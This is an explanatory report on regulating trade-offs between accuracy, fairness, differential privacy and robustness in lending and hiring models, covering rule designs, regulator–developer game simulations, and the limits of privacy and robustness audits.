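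The comparison is difficult when the fairer model is worse in another way. If the second hiring model were 76% accurate, a court would have to decide whether it still served the employer's needs. If it were equally accurate but leaked more about the people in its training data, the court would have no guidance from the statute, which does not mention privacy or robustness. Title VII also bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out some of the simplest ways to equalise selection rates.

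In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order did not change the statute, so applicants can still sue. But they have to find the better alternative themselves, and they usually cannot see the employer's model or data until a lawsuit forces the employer to disclose them.

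## Ways to write a joint requirement

A court applying Title VII compares hiring models on their selection rates and on how well they serve the employer. A joint requirement needs a similar comparison that also covers privacy and robustness. Lawmakers and standards bodies could write the requirement as a separate minimum for each property, an order of priority, a weighted score, a ban on dominated models, or a duty to test, explain and publish the choice of model. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one.

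The five forms can lead to different decisions from the same facts. Suppose a lender has trained five models to predict who will repay a loan. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy when applicants slightly alter their details to win approval, for example by overstating their income.

| Model | Accuracy | ε | Accuracy gap | Accuracy on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 | 3 points | 40% |
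| B | 87% | 3 | 6 points | 42% |
| C | 85% | 8 | 4 points | 60% |
| D | 82% | 3 | 3 points | 45% |
| E | 84% | 8 | 5 points | 55% |

Model A is the most accurate, and C is the most robust. B and D share the strongest privacy guarantee, and A and D share the smallest accuracy gap.

### Separate minimums

Minimums stop a company from trading one person's protection for another's benefit. A leak harms the people in the training data, and a gap harms applicants from the worse-served group. Under a minimum, greater accuracy for everyone else can't make up for either harm. Developers also know the target before they start. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests this approach for credit scoring. The lender discards every model that fails the four-fifths rule of thumb, then picks the most accurate of the rest.

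The danger is that no model meets every limit. Suppose a regulator requires an ε of at most 3, a gap of at most 3 points and at least 60% accuracy on altered inputs. Only B and D meet the privacy limit, but B's gap is too large and D gets just 45% of altered inputs right, so the lender has no model it may use. If the regulator drops the robustness limit, only D passes, and the lender must use its least accurate model even though that model gets most altered inputs wrong.

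Under a minimum, a near miss also counts the same as a complete failure, since 59% on altered inputs fails just as 10% does. A lender that has met the 3-point limit on the gap gains nothing under the rule by reducing it to 1.

### An order of priority

Ranking the properties by priority always produces an answer. The lender picks the model that does best on the most important property and uses the next property only to break ties. Lawmakers need to agree only on the order. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) defines the procedure formally and notes that its result is always on the Pareto frontier.

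If privacy comes first and fairness second, the lender picks D, which ties with B on ε but has a smaller gap. If robustness comes first, the lender picks C. If fairness comes first, A and D tie, and the choice between them depends on which property comes next.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, advises companies to set the order of priorities with a model's users and the people it will be used to judge, before developing the model. That makes it harder to adjust the priorities to suit a finished model. Cresswell also argues that a company cannot use a model that breaks discrimination or privacy law, however accurate it is. This is a reply to the argument that accuracy should always come first because no amount of fairness or robustness makes an inaccurate model useful.

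Strict priority can lead to absurd choices, because a tiny gain in privacy outweighs any loss of fairness. For example, a sixth model with an ε of 2.9 and a gap of 20 points would displace D. Real models rarely tie exactly, so the properties further down the list would hardly ever affect the choice.

A tolerance helps, but only if the rule defines it carefully. Suppose differences in ε of up to 0.5 count as ties, and three models have these figures:

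| Model | ε | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 6 points |
| Y | 3.4 | 5 points |
| Z | 3.8 | 4 points |

Y beats X because they tie on privacy and Y has the smaller gap. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because X's ε is lower by more than the tolerance, so no model is best. The rule avoids this cycle if it measures the tolerance from the lowest ε available. Only X and Y then qualify, and the lender picks Y because it has the smaller gap.

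Ranking goals by priority can be as arbitrary as assigning them weights. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) ranks four goals but finds a natural order for only two, so its experiments use two different orders. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may settle conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate without weighing the risks and benefits.

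The losses from a fixed order of priority also depend on the data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines what happens when a company discloses several models of nearly equal accuracy. If an attack defeats one model, others may still work, but each extra model reveals more about the training data. In the paper's units, each unit of privacy lost added about two units of robustness on the Compas crime data and about one on FICO credit data. A regulator who set the same order for both uses would ignore this roughly twofold difference.

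### A weighted score

A weighted score combines every property into one number. The lender rescales each property so that the best of the five models gets 1 and the worst gets 0. C's accuracy of 85% is three-eighths of the way from the worst (82%) to the best (90%), so it gets 0.375. C also gets 0 for privacy, 0.667 for its gap and 1 for robustness, which gives a total of 2.04 with equal weights. Doubling a property's weight counts its score twice.

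| Model | Equal weights | Double weight on accuracy | Double weight on robustness | Double weight on accuracy and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | **3.00** | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 1.73 | 2.35 | 1.83 | **3.35** |
| C | 2.04 | 2.42 | **3.04** | 2.42 |
| D | **2.25** | 2.25 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| E | 1.33 | 1.58 | 2.08 | 1.58 |

Every model except E comes first under one of these sets of weights, so whoever sets the weights effectively chooses the model.

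Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, gives a principled reason to add scores anyway, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

1. Imagine one adviser for each measure, who cares about nothing else.
2. A lender has to choose between two training methods with uncertain results, and every adviser thinks the two are equally good.
3. A lender who cares only about these measures should then also think the two methods equally good.
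4. Harsanyi's theorem shows that any overall score with this property must be a weighted sum of the values that the advisers place on their own measures, plus a constant.

Kinney concludes that people should argue about the weights, and about how much each level of a measure is worth, but not about whether to add the weighted values. The theorem doesn't depend on what the measures are, so Kinney's argument about accuracy and fairness also applies to privacy and robustness.

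Step 3 is the weak point. Suppose one training method is equally likely to produce a model that is good on both privacy and fairness or one that is bad on both. Another always produces a model that is good on one and bad on the other, with even chances of each. The privacy adviser and the fairness adviser each see a 50% chance of a good result from either method, so under step 3 the lender must be indifferent between them. But a regulator who especially fears a model that both leaks data and discriminates has good reason to prefer the second method. Kinney accepts that avoiding very bad results matters when the scores stand for real people's well-being, but replies that these advisers are imaginary. That reply is less convincing for a lender, because leaks and unfair decisions harm real customers and applicants. Kinney's framework can include an extra penalty for failing on two measures at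 once, but only if someone decides to add it.

Rescaling causes a more practical problem. Suppose the lender adds a model F with 82% accuracy, an ε of 50, a gap of 6 points and 40% accuracy on altered inputs. Every other model dominates F, so nobody would use it. But F stretches the privacy scale, so an ε of 8 now scores 0.89 instead of 0. With equal weights, C rises to 2.94 and overtakes D, which stays at 2.25. A lender could therefore change the result by training a bad model on purpose. A regulator can prevent this by fixing both ends of each scale in advance.

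Rankings based on composite scores vary in how much they depend on scoring choices. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found that the winner of an 11-team contest for AI agents kept first place only when the scoring settings stayed close to the official ones. The scale of one component mattered more than the relative weight of the two main ones. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, found that its ranking stayed fairly stable under several different weightings. Regulators could require a company to recalculate its ranking in this way and publish the results. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a ranking of countries, did so for 47 sets of choices about scaling, weights and ways of combining scores.

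Weighted scores also have a bias against balanced models. Suppose one model scores 1 on privacy and 0 on fairness, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. Neither of the others dominates the third, but whatever the weights, one of them has a weighted average of at least 0.5, so the third never comes first. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) found many undominated models that never came first among language models from 2023 and 2024, using up to 100 million random sets of weights. This happened to three of the seven undominated models in one comparison and six of the 11 in another. Steinle concludes that being undominated is a poor sign of trustworthiness, but the result could equally show that adding scores favours lopsided models.

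### A ban on dominated models

A ban on dominated models needs no judgement about which property matters most. The lender cannot defend using model E, because model C has the same ε and is better on everything else. The ban targets avoidable harm from poor tuning, and nobody has to give up any protection.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that less discriminatory alternatives are often easy to find. They retrained a model on random resamples of the Adult income data up to 100 times and kept the version with the smallest difference in selection rates between groups. On new data, the difference was smaller on average, with no loss of performance.

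When two groups repay at different rates, a difference in selection rates is mathematically unavoidable only above a certain accuracy. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 in one group and 400 in the other would repay. A perfect model approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Equalising the rates with the fewest mistakes means approving 200 people in the second group who would not repay, or refusing 200 in the first who would. Either way the model makes 200 mistakes about 2,000 people, so its accuracy is 90%. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a lender whose model is less accurate than that cannot claim that its unequal approval rates are mathematically unavoidable. But the calculation assumes that someone knows who will repay, so it does not show that the lender can train a model with equal rates and 90% accuracy.

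Alternative models look better in hindsight than they are. With records of past applicants, anyone can write a rule that approves exactly the ones who repaid, plus every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and treats groups of new applicants equally, but it would ruin the lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to work on future applicants. They would judge whether a company did wrong using only the data it had before it deployed the model.

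*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to search for less discriminatory models. Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, so companies may object that the search has no end. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, when the population is known, an algorithm can efficiently get within any chosen margin of the least discriminatory model. A rule that counts only alternatives that are better by some minimum amount would therefore protect a company that had searched properly.

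The ban alone decides little, because the lender may still choose A, B, C or D. In Steinle's two comparisons of language models, 7 of 8 models were undominated in one and 11 of 21 in the other. Adding measures makes domination rarer. For example, if the rule also counted running costs and E were slightly cheaper to run than C, C would no longer dominate E.

A model can also be undominated and still be unacceptable. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that, for some fairness measures, the frontier includes rules that favour people who are less likely to succeed over people who are more likely to. It also shows that the position of the frontier between fairness and performance depends on the population, what the decision-maker wants and the fairness measure, but not on how the developer built the algorithm, so a regulator could estimate the frontier without access to a company's methods.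 The quality of the estimate would depend on the search used to produce it. In a bank-lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) plots about 160,000 combinations of cut-offs for men and women and cautions that the plot may not show the whole frontier.

### A duty to test, explain and publish

A duty to explain suits cases where nobody yet knows what limits would be reasonable. The explanations give applicants and auditors something to challenge, and build up the evidence a regulator would need to set minimums later. The UK regulator's guidance takes this form. In an earlier blog post, the regulator also asked organisations to record how a decision fits their appetite for risk, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Publishes Blog Post on AI and Trade-Offs Between Data Protection Principles*.

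The lender could satisfy this duty with any of the five models, including E, if it gave a reason. The record is most useful when it includes the rejected models. If the lender publishes only A's figures, applicants cannot tell whether an ε of 8 was necessary. If it publishes all five rows, they can see that D would have cut ε to 3 but lowered accuracy by 8 points. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing among private and fair models, proposes such a record, called a "selection contract", which contains the requirement, every model that met it, the model chosen and the reasons.

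A model has to be tested again after every change. Cresswell describes an invented bank whose compliance team found a credit card model fair. The privacy team then asked for better protection, so the developers retrained the model with DP-SGD. Nobody repeated the fairness test, and the new model rejected financially secure women. Each team had done its own job, but an automatic fairness test after each retraining would have caught the problem.

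### Combining the forms

A regulator can combine minimum standards, a ban on dominated models and a published order of priority. Suppose it sets modest minimum standards for the lender: at least 80% accuracy, an ε of at most 8, a gap of at most 5 points and at least 45% accuracy on altered inputs. A and B fail on altered inputs, and B also fails on the gap. The ban on dominated models removes E, leaving C and D. The order of priority then decides between them, with D chosen if privacy comes first and C if robustness does. Because the minimum standards only need to exclude intolerable models, they can be loose enough for several models to pass.

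### What a usable requirement has to specify

Whichever of these forms a requirement takes, it is easy to evade unless it specifies how to measure and compare the models. Sanchez and colleagues write a requirement as six entries: the fairness criterion, the largest allowed disparity, the privacy budget, the groups to compare, the performance measure and the rule of priority. When their system converted plain-language statements, such as a wish for "strict" fairness, into numbers, it got all the entries right in 86% of cases. One of its most common mistakes was confusing "strict" with "moderate", so a law should state the numbers.

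**The metric.** A joint requirement has to name its fairness measure. Fairness measures conflict, as the eight in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) typically do, so a limit on "unfairness" would let a company choose the one on which it looks best. The requirement also has to fix ε, δ and the unit of privacy. Suppose D's ε of 3 covers one loan application and C's ε of 8 covers everything about one customer. Leaving δ aside, a customer with four applications is guaranteed only an ε of 12 under D, so C protects that customer better.

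**The groups.** The requirement should name the groups and apply to each one on every property. D's 45% accuracy on altered inputs could mean 47% for nine-tenths of applicants and 27% for a minority group that makes up the rest. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in network attack detectors trained by several organisations without pooling their data. Separate tests of privacy and robustness can miss failures that appear only when the tester also checks detection of each type of attack, including rare ones.

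**The attack.** A robustness score depends on what the attacker may change and how hard the attacker tries. For a lender, the rule might let a simulated applicant overstate income by up to 10% but not change a verified date of birth. Part of the test should use only the model's decisions, since gradient masking can defeat attacks that rely on gradients. Attacks improve over time, so a regulator has to update the list of attacks used in the test. For the same reason, it may want privacy requirements to include both a limit on the differential privacy parameter ε and a test against privacy attacks.

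**The tuning procedure.** Yaghini and colleagues warn companies not to blame privacy protection for unfairness that has another cause. B and D have the same ε, but B's gap is twice as large, so the lender cannot blame privacy for all of it. A requirement could make the company try the same number of settings for each kind of model, choose among them using data kept out of the final test, and report several training runs.

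**The margin of error.** Suppose the lender tests D on 1,000 applicants from each group. The standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points, so a measured gap of 3 points could easily come from a true gap of 1 or 5. If the lender has to show with 95% confidence that the true gap is below 3 points, it passes only if the measured gap is about 0.2 or less. If the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the true gap is above 3 points, the lender passes with a measured gap of up to about 5.8. With 12,000 applicants per group, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. The rule should state the size of the test and which side has the burden of proof, because on small tests these matter more than the limit itself.

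**Before a limit takes effect, somebody should try to train a model that meets it.** Sanchez and colleagues did so on five datasets with an ε of 1, setting a maximum disparity and a minimum accuracy for each. Their models met both targets on three datasets. On a set of student records, the disparity was 6 points, above the limit of 5, and on diabetes data the models missed both targets. Even the successes are doubtful, because the paper reports 82% accuracy for the model that met both targets on Adult but elsewhere gives 51% for private and fair training on the same data and 80% for ordinary training.

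The best achievable trade-off between fairness and performance depends on the population, so a limit that works for a national bank may be impossible for a small lender to meet. If nobody can comply, the regulator has to choose a limit to relax or conclude that nobody should automate this decision yet. For the invented lender, lowering the robustness minimum from 60% to 45% admits D, while allowing an ε of 8 and a gap of 4 points admits C.

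### Who should set the balance

Kinney argues that the weights must come from deliberation, because no formal argument can supply them. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* recommends that regulators set a mandatory baseline, because only they can enforce it, and that standards bodies supply the detail, because they can revise it faster and across borders. It also recommends that developers involve users and others in choosing the fairness measure before releasing a system.

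That division has a problem, because some of the details are political. A committee that chooses between equal approval rates and equal opportunity is deciding who gets loans, even if the choice appears in a technical annex. Lawmakers could reasonably set the fairness measure, the groups and the order of priority themselves, and leave the choice of attacks, sample sizes and tuning to the standards bodies.

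### What people say they would trade

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States about trade-offs in automated decisions. Each person considered either a mortgage, a job application, a prison sentence or medical insurance, then answered four questions, each setting one goal against another. Each question had four options, ranging from full protection of one goal to full protection of the other, with no neutral choice. "Security" meant resistance to manipulation, and the privacy risk in the table is membership inference.

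| Share who put | Mortgage | Job | Prison | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 75% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy over security | 74% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Privacy over fairness | 60% | 24% | 37% | 54% |
| Privacy over security | 67% | 43% | 51% | 52% |
| Security over fairness | 67% | 49% | 60% | 55% |

About 100 people answered each question in each setting, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and those between 40% and 60% are hard to tell from an even split. The 54% for insurance is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of the same answers adds up to 61%. The preference for accuracy is clear in every setting. The settings differ most when privacy conflicts with fairness, where 60% protected privacy in the mortgage case but 24% did in the job case.

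Sector may not have caused that difference. In the job case, the private fact at risk was a criminal record, which some participants thought an employer ought to know. In the mortgage case, it was membership of a minority group. The sector and the private fact changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

The wording probably reduced support for fairness. The questions described bias as favouring brunettes, and some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another, though favouring one group has much the same effect on everyone else. Bosri and colleagues chose neutral words so that participants wouldn't just give the most respectable-sounding answer, and they acknowledge that other wording might change the results. Many participants also regarded inaccurate or manipulated results as unfair, so those who chose accuracy over "fairness" may have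 been choosing one kind of fairness over another.

For the invented lender, the mortgage answers would rank accuracy and privacy above security, and security above fairness. The lender picks A if accuracy comes first, and D if privacy comes first and security second. The survey results don't settle which, because respondents were not asked to choose between accuracy and privacy. A majority's preference is also a poor basis for a fairness limit, which exists partly to protect people the majority can outvote.

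Participants also judged whether a machine should decide at all. For mortgages, 72.5% found a human decision acceptable, compared with 46.2% for an automated one. They also preferred human decisions for jobs and prison sentences, but the preference was not significant for insurance. A regulator could therefore require the lender to add a sixth row to its table, showing how accurate, fair and easy to deceive its loan officers are.

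## Whether developers would comply: simulations of regulators, and the limits of audits

The choice among the lender's five models assumed that the lender follows the rule. A company may find it cheaper to break the rule and pay a fine, or it may pass the test without meeting the requirement. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of fines with a game, a model from economics in which each player picks the best reply to the others' choices.

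### How the game works

A model builder wants the most accurate model. A fairness regulator and a privacy regulator announce a specification (γ, ε), where γ is the largest fairness gap they allow and ε the largest privacy budget. They then measure the gap γ̂ and the budget ε̂ of the model that the builder releases, and fine any excess in proportion:

fairness fine = C_fair · max(0, γ̂ − γ)

privacy fine = C_priv · max(0, ε̂ − ε)

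The regulators choose the rates C_fair and C_priv. The builder releases the model with the lowest loss:

loss = error + λ_fair · fairness fine + λ_priv · privacy fine

The two λ values convert fines into equivalent amounts of error. With λ_fair = 0.3, a fairness fine of 0.1 is as bad for the builder as 3 more percentage points of error. Only the builder knows these values.

An algorithm called ParetoPlay simulates the game.

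1. Train many models with different values of γ and ε, and keep the undominated ones as an estimate of the Pareto frontier. All three players can see it.
2. The regulators pick a starting point on the frontier.
3. The builder moves γ and ε a small step in the direction that lowers its loss, as estimated from the frontier.
4. Each regulator adjusts its fine rate if necessary and moves its own number, γ or ε, towards stricter protection.
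5. After every move, train a real model at the new values and recalculate the frontier.
6. Shrink the step and repeat.

Yaghini and colleagues proved that the game leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by ignoring a signal that everyone sees. The signal in this game is the shared frontier, which plays the same role as a traffic light does for drivers.

### A fine and the lender's response

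For one collection of face photographs, Yaghini and colleagues estimated λ_fair = 0.3 and λ_priv = 0.01, and found that C_fair = 3 and C_priv = 1.5 worked well. Suppose the same values apply to the invented lender, and the regulators allow a gap of 3 points and an ε of 3. Model A has an ε of 8, so its privacy fine is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is equivalent to 7.5 points of error when multiplied by λ_priv. Model B's gap is 3 points too large, so its fairness fine is 3 × 0.03 = 0.09, which is equivalent to 2.7 points of error when multiplied by λ_fair.

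| Model | Error | Privacy fine, as error | Fairness fine, as error | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| B | 13 | 0 | 2.7 | **15.7** |
| C | 15 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 23.4 |
| D | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| E | 16 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 25.3 |

Without fines, the lender releases A. The fines lead it to release B instead, which replaces a privacy violation with a fairness violation. It pays the fairness fine because D, the only model that complies, is 5 points less accurate than B. To make D the lender's best choice, the regulators would need to set the fairness rate above 5.6 and the privacy rate above 1.6, so that each fine exceeds what the lender gains from the violation.

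The regulators don't know λ, but they can estimate how much accuracy a developer gains from a violation. They train pairs of models with the same gap and different privacy budgets on their own data. For example, moving from D to A raises ε by 5 and accuracy by 8 points, or 1.6 points per unit of ε.

Very high penalty rates also have drawbacks. A lender that complies owes no penalty whatever the rate, but a high rate makes a regulator's measurement error expensive, and a lender that can't make money with D will leave the market.

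### What the simulations found

Most of the experiments used FairPATE, a private training method in which many networks, each trained on a separate part of the private data, vote with added noise on the labels of public images. The released model learns from those labels and declines to answer when an answer would break the limit on how much the rate of positive decisions can differ between groups. The builder therefore cares about the share of queries answered as well as accuracy. Three games used face photographs, and a fourth trained a digit classifier with DPSGD-Global-Adapt.

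Without fines, all four games began within the specification and ended outside it, on either fairness or privacy. In the digits game, the fairness gap was the difference between how much accuracy 2s and 8s lost to private training. The builder could shrink this gap by weakening privacy, which also made the model more accurate. The gap ended up smaller than the regulator required, but ε exceeded its limit.

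When the builder, rather than the regulators, chose the starting point, its models were on average 5 points more accurate, and the share of queries they answered was 5 points higher. Disparity was only 0.02 higher, but ε was 4 higher, which is a large difference in a simulation that kept ε between 1 and 10. Part of this advantage may come from the algorithm, because each step is about two-thirds the size of the one before, which gives the starting point a lasting influence. The advice that regulators should publish numbers before companies build their models is sensible anyway.

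With a fairness rate of 3 and a privacy rate of 1.5, disparity stayed within its limit and accuracy did not fall, though a lower fairness rate would have let the model answer up to 8% more queries. Very high privacy rates, especially with low fairness rates, weakened privacy, raising ε by 0.25 on average.

Yaghini and colleagues also simulated regulators who knew nothing about the builder's λ and set both rates at 1. Many games then ended with disparity 6 points above the limit. Raising both rates to 3 removed the fairness violations but made the privacy violations larger, so the regulators had to raise the privacy rate again, to 4.5. As with the lender, the two regulators had to set their fines together.

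### Where the game differs from real regulation

The players in these simulations are formulas, and no experiment involved a real company or regulator. The face datasets ranged from about 24,000 to 203,000 photographs. Yaghini and colleagues found that each task had its own frontier, and they warn that a recommendation based on classifying age may be useless or too strict for classifying gender.

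The game also needs both sides to have similar data. In one test the builder used one face collection, UTKFace, and the regulators used another, FairFace. The game usually ended within the specification, although the builder's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators'. In one run, however, no model trained on the regulators' data at that privacy budget had a fairness gap above the limit. The regulators saw no violation and charged no fine, while the builder kept relaxing fairness until its model broke the limit on the builder's data.

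These regulators can fine a company at no cost, and they always do. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), another game model, includes a cost to the regulator of punishing unsafe developers, so some regulators may not bother. A game with one builder also can't show what happens along a supply chain. In the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak safety minimum that applied only to companies adapting a general-purpose model left products less safe than no rule at all. A lender that buys its model from a supplier is in the same position as those companies.

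### Passing by mixing models

Fines punish a violation after the regulator finds it, whereas *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme that discourages a company from entering the market with a bad model. The company pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value rises or falls with the model's test results. In one experiment the fee was 15 and the licence could be worth at most 250. The licence for a bird classifier trained with GroupDRO to protect the worst-performing group reached the maximum, while the licence for an ordinary classifier that relied on the image background never became worth the fee.

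Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can exclude every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Separate minimums for several properties usually break this condition. Suppose the lender's model must reach 80% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 50% on altered ones. One model scores 90% and 40%, and another scores 75% and 70%, so each fails one test. If the lender sends each applicant to one of the two with equal probability, its average scores are 82.5% and 55%, and it passes both tests, even though about half the applicants are still assessed by a model that is easy to deceive.

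A regulator can treat every such mixture as a failure, but it then also rejects an honest company whose single model scores 82.5% and 55%. It can instead set an enforceable limit on a weighted average, but this lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. A simpler answer is to make the company show that each model meets the limits and record which model made each decision. That requires access to the company's systems, whereas Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only the model's results.

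### What a privacy audit can show

The game assumes that the privacy regulator can measure ε̂. This was easy in the simulations, because the program had trained each model itself. It is harder for an outside regulator, because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Training with and without noise could in principle produce the same parameters, even though only the run with noise would be private.

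What an auditor can do is attack the model and work backwards. Since an attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε · FPR + δ, a successful attack proves that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack finds 40% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. It could be much higher, because a better attack might exist. An audit therefore shows a violation only when this lower bound exceeds the ε that the company claims, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains.

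The number of trials limits the result too. A common design trains 200 models with a planted record, called a canary, and 200 without it. Even if the attack is right about all 400, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below 1.5% and the TPR is above 98.5%. This gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.2, so this audit could not disprove a false claim of ε = 5. Auditors often get higher figures by assuming that the leakage follows a bell curve.

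Newer methods plant thousands of canaries in a single training run. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their method with those of Steinke and colleagues (2023) and Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025). They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 correctly at ε = 8, then considered three real mistakes that developers make. The table gives each audit's lower bound on ε.

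| Training | True ε | Steinke | Mahloujifar | Agrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the declared sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The company claims 8, so an audit catches a mistake only if it produces a figure above 8. Steinke and colleagues' method caught none of the three mistakes, Mahloujifar and colleagues' caught two, and Agrawal and colleagues' caught all three. All three audits had access to the noisy gradients at every training step, which an auditor with only the finished model does not.

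The same figures show why an audit can't replace a proof. A rule that accepted audited values would let a correct model with ε = 8 pass a limit of 4 if the company chose the weakest of the three audits. It would also make the fines ineffective. For example, if the regulators raise the lender's rates to 6 for fairness and 1.7 for privacy, D becomes its best choice. But if they measure A's ε at 6.7 instead of 8, A's loss falls from 18.5 to about 16.2, which is below D's 18, so the lender releases A.

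A low audit result is not always a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model, and few real attackers do. If the audit used the best available attack, the audited ε may be closer than the proven ε to the risk from someone who sees only the final model.

### How a model can pass without a guarantee

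*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple way to make audits detect almost no privacy leakage. After each pass through the data, the method drops the few training examples in each class with the most extreme gradients, up to 10% of the data in total. Canaries are unusual by design, so the filter tends to remove them before the model memorises them. The proven ε does not change, because if two datasets differ in one record, they still differ in at most one after the most extreme examples are dropped from each.

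With a proven ε of 10, the audited ε fell from 2.9 to 0 for one kind of canary on CIFAR-10 and from 2.5 to 0.7 for mislabelled digits. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in 24 of 25 settings. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filter protects people better than the proof shows or the audits miss some of the leakage.

Modi and colleagues also trained a model with the filter but no privacy noise, and planted 500 mislabelled images as canaries. An attack that used only the model's predicted labels found 0.95% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 28.5% against HAMP, a defence that hides how confident the model is. A dishonest company could exploit this, because the filtered model would look nearly private in this audit despite having no privacy guarantee. The filter might also harm ordinary people with unusual records, because it can remove those records along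 with the canaries. Modi and colleagues found this harm mild when the minority group was large enough or the filter removed few records.

### Fairness and robustness tests

A fairness audit measures the gap directly, but only for people whose group the auditor knows, and developers can cite privacy as a reason not to provide that information. According to *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Google told the EU that developers should prioritize privacy technology, and that this would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets or to give authorities direct access to data. The difficulty is real, since auditors can't check data for bias if a company has encrypted it or never collected it. But by choosing the privacy technology, the company also decides how much an auditor can see.

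A company can pass an audit more easily if it is allowed to choose the fairness measure. The private employment model that Demelius and colleagues tested looked fair when judged by accuracy but not by equalised odds, so a company selling it could report only the accuracy gap and still be telling the truth.

In a robustness test, the error also favours the developer. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack could lower it. Boenisch and colleagues found gradient masking in some private networks, and a developer who tested such a network with only a gradient-based attack would report it as robust. Certified methods give a lower limit instead, though only for the kind of alteration the proof covers.

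### Evidence a regulator should demand

For privacy, the limit should apply to a proven ε, and the audit should only be used to catch errors in the proof or the code. The company would have to hand over the training code, the clipping limit, the noise, the sampling rate, the number of steps, the unit of privacy and the number of tuning runs, with a record showing that this code produced the released model. The auditor should plant canaries that the company can't identify in advance. The auditor should also run the same audit on a deliberately broken copy of the training code, for example one with half the noise, because an audit that misses the broken copy provides little evidence about the real code.

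To check fairness, the regulator should ask for the group, the true outcome and the model's decision for every test case, so that it can calculate whichever measure the law specifies. The cases should come from the company's own customers, because the regulators in the simulated game missed a violation that did not appear in their own data. To check robustness, the auditor needs the full model and a description of its defences, and should design at least one attack against those defences and another that uses only the model's decisions.

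Companies will object that disclosure reveals trade secrets or helps people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a test for such objections. Large differences between social groups, or errors that fall mostly on one type of outcome, would create a presumption in favour of disclosure that the company could try to rebut. The regulator would first have to obtain group labels and outcomes, because it cannot see those patterns without them.

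Bank examiners in the United States already have this kind of access, because they can inspect a lender's models and records without waiting for a complaint. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) studies lenders' fair-lending programmes, the longest-running efforts to make algorithms fair, and credits this supervisory power for much of the programmes' success. It finds that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost completely lack such a power. Its evidence concerns fairness in lending, where examiners have decades of practice and agree on what to look for. Examiners do not yet have that experience or agreement for privacy budgets or adversarial robustness.
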